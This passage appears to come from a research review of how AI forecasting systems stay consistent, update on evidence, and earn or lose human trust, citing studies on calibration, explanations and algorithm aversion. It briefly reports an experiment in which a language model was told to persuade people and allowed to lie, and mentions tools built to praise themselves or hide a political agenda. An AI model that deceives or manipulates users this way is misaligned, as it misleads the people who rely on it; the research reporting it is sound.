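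The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed three of the rules. The last two columns give correlations across different forecasters, and a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Rule | Failed, platform questions | Failed, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, platform | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
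| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Averaging rule for indicators | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini broke the averaging rule nearly half the time, but we can infer little about a forecaster's accuracy from how often it breaks the rule. With a second measure of inconsistency, the correlations for this rule were 0.77 and 0.06, which is largely inconclusive. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the check. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey a rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule but not reliably more accurate. The check can find lists of indicators that can't be right, but a list that passes may still be useless.

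Later results on consistency are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that most models correctly handle related questions, such as those where only one outcome can happen. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes contradictions as "the rule rather than the exception", because systems forecast each event separately. In its example, a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. Both papers could be right, since a model may handle related questions correctly when given them together but still contradict itself when given one at a time.

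### How forecasts change during research

The averaging rule also applies over time, so nobody should be able to tell from today's forecast alone whether tomorrow's will be higher. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models' written reasoning. A separate model estimated the probability expressed at each step, and the researchers checked whether the starting probability predicted the next change. If the rule holds, the slope of that relationship is zero.

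The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups where a model reasoned by itself, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, the slope averaged 0.037. At that rate, the gap between two forecasts that start 50 points apart grows by about 2 points at each step, which adds up over a long chain of reasoning. Set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores.

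This is a reason to worry about systems that reason for a long time without finding anything new. It doesn't show how those systems respond to an indicator, because He and colleagues studied only the models' own reasoning and left new outside evidence for later work. An organisation that saves its system's forecasts every morning could calculate the same slope.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, followed systems that did search for new evidence. Their system regularly stops to write down its current probabilities, its evidence and what to look up next. They trained two versions with different reinforcement learning methods, called PPO and GRPO, and compared the first and last forecasts that each version wrote down during its research. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

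| Questions | PPO, first | PPO, last | GRPO, first | GRPO, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Research improved the forecasts in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, GRPO's average confidence in its top answer rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its score got slightly worse. An official who saw only the rise in confidence would have thought the research had improved the forecasts.

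Some forecasts changed by more than 50 percentage points. One question, which resolved no, was whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week. PPO found a report of a price above $189 and gave a 98% chance. It lowered this to 45% after taking into account that only prices after the question's creation counted and finding a market price that favoured no. On another question, which resolved yes, GRPO gave a 4% chance that a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". It raised this to 95% after finding that a central character was half leprechaun and that the market price for yes was high.

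Both changes were improvements, but such reversals should be rare. By the averaging rule, a 98% forecast should fall to 45% or lower no more than about 4% of the time, and a 4% forecast should reach 95% about as rarely. Chai and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often reversals happen, but a developer could count them. A list of events to watch wouldn't have warned anyone about the Airbnb reversal, because the forecast changed when the system read the rules more carefully. The statement of confidence should cover this risk under responsiveness to new information.

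The study doesn't test whether the system could have predicted what would change its forecasts. The system's to-do lists would allow a partial test, since someone could check whether the searches it marked as most useful moved the forecast more than the others did.

Developers shouldn't reward a system just for changing its forecast. The instructions for one forecasting system, in *AlphaBet* (2026), include the warning that "numerical movement is not evidence of a good update". The scoring guide that Chai and colleagues used in training gives full marks for an unchanged forecast when there is no important new information.

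*LEAP* (2026) describes a design that leaves less room for a forecast to depart from the changes stated in advance. A language model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and estimates how strongly it bears on the outcome, and a separate probabilistic model updates the forecast. If such a system stored its estimates for a ballot in advance and used them when the ballot came, the forecast would change exactly as stated, though the estimates of 80% and 20% could still be wrong.

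### Do counterfactual explanations help people?

Researchers have built many methods for generating counterfactual explanations but seldom test them on people. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing such methods include any evaluation with users.

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested such explanations with seven therapists and ten people without clinical training. Participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth and judged the quality of the movement, first alone and then with an AI's assessment. In one condition, they saw the three measurements that mattered most to the AI. In the other, they also saw how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different score. The AI was wrong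 on five of the eight cases in each condition.

With the counterfactuals, people rejected more of the AI's assessments, both wrong and right:

| | Therapists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong assessments rejected | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
| Extra right assessments rejected | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%, but that figure is the net gain in correct decisions, 29 out of 136. Overreliance fell by more than that, with people accepting 39 fewer of the AI's 85 wrong assessments, but they also rejected 10 more of its 51 right ones. At those rates, counterfactuals would lead to worse decisions if the AI were right more than about 70% of the time, or about 52% for the therapists alone. The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the AI did badly. It did much better in its normal tests, scoring 0.93 and 0.79 out of 1 on the two parts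 of the assessment.

These counts may also overstate the effect on overreliance. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the therapists' scores by 8.6 points without counterfactuals and 2.8 points with them. The other participants' scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points. Those differences are modest compared with 28 extra rejections out of 50, so the videos in one condition may have been easier. The study had only 17 participants, which is too few to settle this.

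Counterfactuals also added 18 seconds to each decision, and average trust in the AI fell from 74 to 45 out of 100. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's actual success rate of 37.5% on these cases. But people may have become warier of the AI in general without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

Röber and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw no explanation, another saw how important each feature was, a third saw a single change that would alter the AI's prediction, and a fourth saw a range of such changes. In forecasting, the third group's explanation would be like "250,000 new jobs would change the forecast", and the fourth group's would be like "anything between 200,000 and 400,000 new jobs would change the forecast".

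Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. They also let the AI decide more often, which usually helped because it was more accurate than they were. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, this difference in reliance disappeared.

The differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't significant, despite the abstract's conclusion that ranges are clearly superior. The difference between single changes and no explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). More importantly for indicators, none of the explanations helped people anticipate the AI's prediction for a new house, even when they had seen what would change its predictions. An official may do no better with a list of indicators, so the system should print next to each indicator the forecast that would result from it.

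Officials could also mistake indicators for causes. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes how people use "if only" thoughts to work out what caused a bad outcome and how to prevent the next one. A student who fails an exam may think "if only I hadn't spent so much time with my friends" and decide to go out less next term. The same reasoning can mislead officials when they apply it to an indicator. A ballot raises the chance of a strike from 20% to 50%, but persuading the union to postpone the ballot won't settle the pay dispute. The system should mark which of its indicators are also causes that someone could act on.

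## Does trust follow performance over time?

An official who uses a forecasting system for a year could learn from its many resolved forecasts how much to rely on it. This requires the official to see each outcome, remember what the system forecast, work out whether they would have done better alone, and give the next forecast more or less weight.

### Where the learning breaks down

Many outcomes come too late to affect an official's trust in the system that forecast them. If a system gives a 70% chance that a coalition will collapse within two years, the official may have changed jobs by the time anyone knows the outcome, and the developer will probably have replaced the model.

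Early outcomes are few and noisy. By MacKay's method, a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has about a 38% chance, over ten questions, of beating one who knows the true probabilities. An official who judges a system by its first ten forecasts is therefore judging mostly luck.

The comparison with the official's own judgement is usually missing. Suppose the system gives a rate cut a 70% chance and the cut doesn't come. The forecast looks like a failure, with a Brier score of 0.49. But if the official would have said 85%, their own score would have been 0.72, so the system's forecast was closer than theirs. Few officials write down what they would have said, and hindsight bias makes their memory of it unreliable.

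When people can't see whether an AI's forecasts were right, they judge it by other clues. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research showing that people with little feedback on an AI's performance use rules of thumb that lead to both overreliance and underreliance. One likely clue is whether the AI agrees with them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. Judging a system by agreement works for officials who are usually right, but it will lead those who aren't to prefer the system that shares their mistakes.

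### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

People can draw the wrong conclusion even when they see every outcome immediately. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, usually themselves. Before choosing, some saw how the model did on 10 or 15 practice cases.

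The model beat the human forecasters in every study, but people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This included people who had seen both the model's results and the humans', 83% of whom had just seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and suggest that people lose confidence faster in a model than in a person who makes the same mistake.

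Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. The researchers had described the model that forecast business students' percentiles as sophisticated, but its practice forecasts in the first study were off by 23 percentiles on average. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would have been off by about 25. Going back to human forecasts was still a mistake, because they were off by 27.

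The airline studies are better evidence of an unreasonable aversion because the model's errors were about half as large as people's. Among participants who had seen the model outperform a person, the drop in betting on it was not significant in the first airline study (p = 0.11) but was significant in a larger repeat (p = 0.002).

People don't start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw its results. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. A record of good advice also helped the language model more than the human adviser. The aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 may be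 a poor guide to how people treat a fluent chatbot.

### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts is an easy way to get them to use it. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and chose between using only their own forecasts and using a model's. Some were allowed to adjust the model's forecasts if they chose it.

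| Study | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (288 people) | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| Online (816 people) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by two percentiles were nearly as likely to use it as people who could adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles hardly matters when the model's average error is 17.5. People allowed to make adjustments also forecast better, because more of them used the model.

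In a further study, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how accurate their forecasts had been. Satisfaction with the method fell among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, but not among those who could adjust them, even though the adjusted forecasts had been slightly less accurate.

Letting people make small adjustments to a model's forecasts can help a company whose staff refuse to use a good model. But this control also made people's satisfaction depend less on results. The model in these studies forecast better than its users, so keeping them using it improved their forecasts. A developer with a poor model could also keep its customers by offering the same small adjustment.

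### What a few confident mistakes cost

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust with a betting game. People saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. After each bet, they learned whether the answer was right. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was higher when it was right. For one group, the AI's answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong, with a stated confidence of 70–100%, and then its accuracy and confidence returned to normal.

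Those five mistakes had a lasting effect. People who saw them bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of their judgements right, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who never saw them.

A second experiment varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
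|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

After the AI made five mistakes in a row, people eventually judged its answers almost as well as the group that saw no mistakes, but they kept betting less. Their caution was partly justified, because a calibrated system that states 85% confidence would be wrong five times in a row less than once in 10,000 tries. People were right to conclude that something had broken, and nobody told them that it was working again. The game took about seven minutes, so it can't show how distrust develops over months.

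Mistakes in one subject also damaged trust in another. When the AI made confident mistakes only in maths or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. An official who sees a system fail badly on coups may discount its inflation forecasts, even if those have been good.

People also earned less after the AI showed too little confidence. Those who saw it give five right answers with very low confidence went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for those who saw the confident mistakes and 5.2 for those who saw neither.

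### First impressions and false alarms

The timing of a mistake matters too. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. People reported less trust after a mistake whether it came early or late, but they relied on the advice significantly less only after an early one. Both recovered quickly, while the bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game did not, perhaps because the mistakes in the legal study were occasional instead of a run of confident ones.

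Fairly accurate systems therefore need some luck to avoid early mistakes. A system that is right 80% of the time has a 49% chance of getting at least one of its first three answers wrong.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that reliance doesn't always fall as much as reported trust does. Kahr's result for late mistakes fits this conclusion, but the review adds little evidence because only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors.

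Warning systems are especially likely to look unreliable at first. In the port example, a precaution costs $3 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of a strike is above 30%. If the system's warnings carry an average probability of 40%, six out of ten will be false alarms even when it is perfectly calibrated. There is a 22% chance that the first three warnings will all be false alarms, so an official who gives up after three could easily abandon a system that is working properly.

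Stating the probability makes it clearer that many warnings won't be followed by the event. This may be one reason people in Joslyn and LeClerc's road-ice study trusted forecasts more when these included the uncertainty.

### Outcome feedback or explanations?

Jones and colleagues compared the two directly. In their third experiment, 420 students answered tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then got advice from a language model on five of them. On the first four, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student had been very sure of (95% confident on average). Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line message with its answer. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question.

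The table shows how many gave up their right answer on the fifth question:

| | Learned outcomes, model right so far | Learned outcomes, model wrong so far | No outcomes, model right so far | No outcomes, model wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When people got feedback on outcomes, their reliance on the model followed its record. Arguments made the model more persuasive, but without feedback they didn't help people tell a model that had always been right from one that had always been wrong. Zhang's thesis similarly found that people tended to rely too much on an AI after using it repeatedly, and that common explanations based on the features behind its recommendations didn't fix this.

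Arguments had some value even before the model had a track record. On the first question of the two earlier experiments, it persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. People had firm views on those questions. On questions where they were unsure, which are the ones an official is most likely to consult a system about, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones.

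Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than growing as they see successes. Their third experiment doesn't fit that conclusion well. Among students who talked to a model that had always been right, 67% of those who had learned the outcomes followed it, compared with 38% of those who hadn't, so confirmed successes seem to have increased their trust.

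The 67% also shows a limit of earned trust. These students had good reason to rely on the model, so most of them followed it the first time it was wrong. The researchers had told the model to persuade people and allowed it to lie, and an ordinary forecasting system wouldn't do either. But a system with an excellent record on elections could mislead an official in much the same way on its first question about a coup.

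### Evidence from workplaces

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study. It analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Planners made smaller changes to the forecasts as the forecasts improved, so their reliance followed performance. But they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI, and two laboratory experiments found the same.

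McKinley, Brau and Aloysius report that planners in the field also made larger changes to AI forecasts than to those from the old model. This might partly be because the AI system was new. Larger changes aren't necessarily worse, since a planner may know about a supplier's strike that the forecast doesn't account for.

Retail planners see sales figures soon after they make a forecast, and gig drivers know what they earned by the end of a shift. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Drivers trusted it more when they thought its estimates were accurate. They also trusted it more when it gave a range, although the researchers had expected ranges to reduce trust by making errors more visible.

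The hypotheses grouped drivers who earned more than the estimate with those who earned the estimated amount. If drivers also treat these outcomes alike, a tool could win their trust by always underestimating their earnings, even though its estimates would be inaccurate.

People who work with a system for a long time care about more than its accuracy. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system despite knowing its flaws. Their trust also depended on the system's transparency and consistency, and on their own values.

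### Helping people learn faster

A forecasting system can show an official its scored record before its first forecast, so that the official's first impression rests on hundreds of outcomes rather than a few. The system should break the record down by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts were made, which could keep a wrong forecast about a coup from damaging trust in its inflation forecasts.

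An error rate alone isn't enough. Dietvorst's participants knew that the model would be off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but had no idea how far off they would be themselves, and most of those who couldn't adjust it turned it down. The system should therefore ask officials for their own estimate first and score it too. Here is an invented example, with average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Topic | Outcomes | Official alone | System | Official after seeing the system |
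|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Strikes | 64 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Coups | 4 | Too few | Too few | Too few |

This official should move further towards the system's forecasts on interest rates and less far on strikes. If the two sets of forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, a gap of 0.05 between their average scores is about two standard errors after 64 outcomes. The display should not show which set is more accurate until then.

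Businesses already make a similar comparison, called forecast value added, between the system's forecasts and planners' changed versions. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) analysed about 147,000 forecasts in *Forecast value added in demand planning* and found that planners' changes typically helped for only just over half of products. A planner who saw this comparison for each of their own products could stop changing the forecasts where it doesn't help.

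Short-range questions build a track record faster. A system that forecasts a coalition's collapse within two years can also forecast next month's budget vote and whether a junior minister will resign by Easter. These outcomes give early evidence of how well it forecasts the country's politics. Skill at one month doesn't guarantee skill at two years, though, so the record needs to separate horizons.

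The system should show its errors as prominently as its successes. It could send a monthly list of its five best and five worst forecasts, along with the number of misses to expect. If it made 100 forecasts at 90% probability, about ten should miss, and an official who knows this won't be alarmed by an eleventh miss.

Users also need to know when the model has changed. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, a fault was still hurting people's results 45 questions after it had disappeared. A notice giving the old and new versions' scores on the same live questions would let users judge whether the old failures still matter. It would also warn them not to transfer all their trust in the old version to the new one.

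Most of these measures are inferred from short experiments. An organisation could test them by giving the score table to a random half of its teams and comparing how closely each half's reliance on the system follows its accuracy.

### Trust lock-in

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) warns that people may go on trusting the wrong tools, which it calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and widely used tools gain trust, so a mediocre early tool could become established before better ones exist. Its owner would have a commercial reason to let it praise itself and criticize its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also build a tool that only appears neutral.

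The experiments suggest that the answer depends on whether users see outcomes. Students who never learned the right answers kept following a model that was always wrong, whereas the retailer's planners noticed when forecasts got better or worse. Lock-in is therefore less likely with forecasts of next month's sales than with forecasts of the climate in 2060. Forethought also regards forecasting, except at very long range, as one of the easier cases, because a good system can build up a track record that people can understand.

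Organisations can also keep using a tool for reasons that have little to do with trust. A ministry that has signed a five-year contract, trained its staff and built its reports around one system might keep it even if half the staff thought a rival was better.

Forethought's remedy is to make systems open and auditable, so that outsiders can inspect their internal processes and measure their behaviour. People could then use the audit trail to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. Forethought also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

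For forecasting, measuring behaviour is the more useful half of this proposal. WorldMonitor publishes its rules, but readers can't tell from them how accurate its forecasts are. A scored record shows their accuracy, and a company can provide one without revealing how its system works. Inspecting the system matters more for forecasts that won't resolve for decades, and for finding out whether a tool favours its owner's interests.

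Audits won't help if buyers ignore them, so a ministry could write a yearly comparison into its contract. The system and at least one rival would answer the same live questions as the ministry's own staff, and the ministry could leave without penalty if its system lost by an agreed margin. This would also keep staff making their own forecasts, so the ministry would still know what it would have done without the system.
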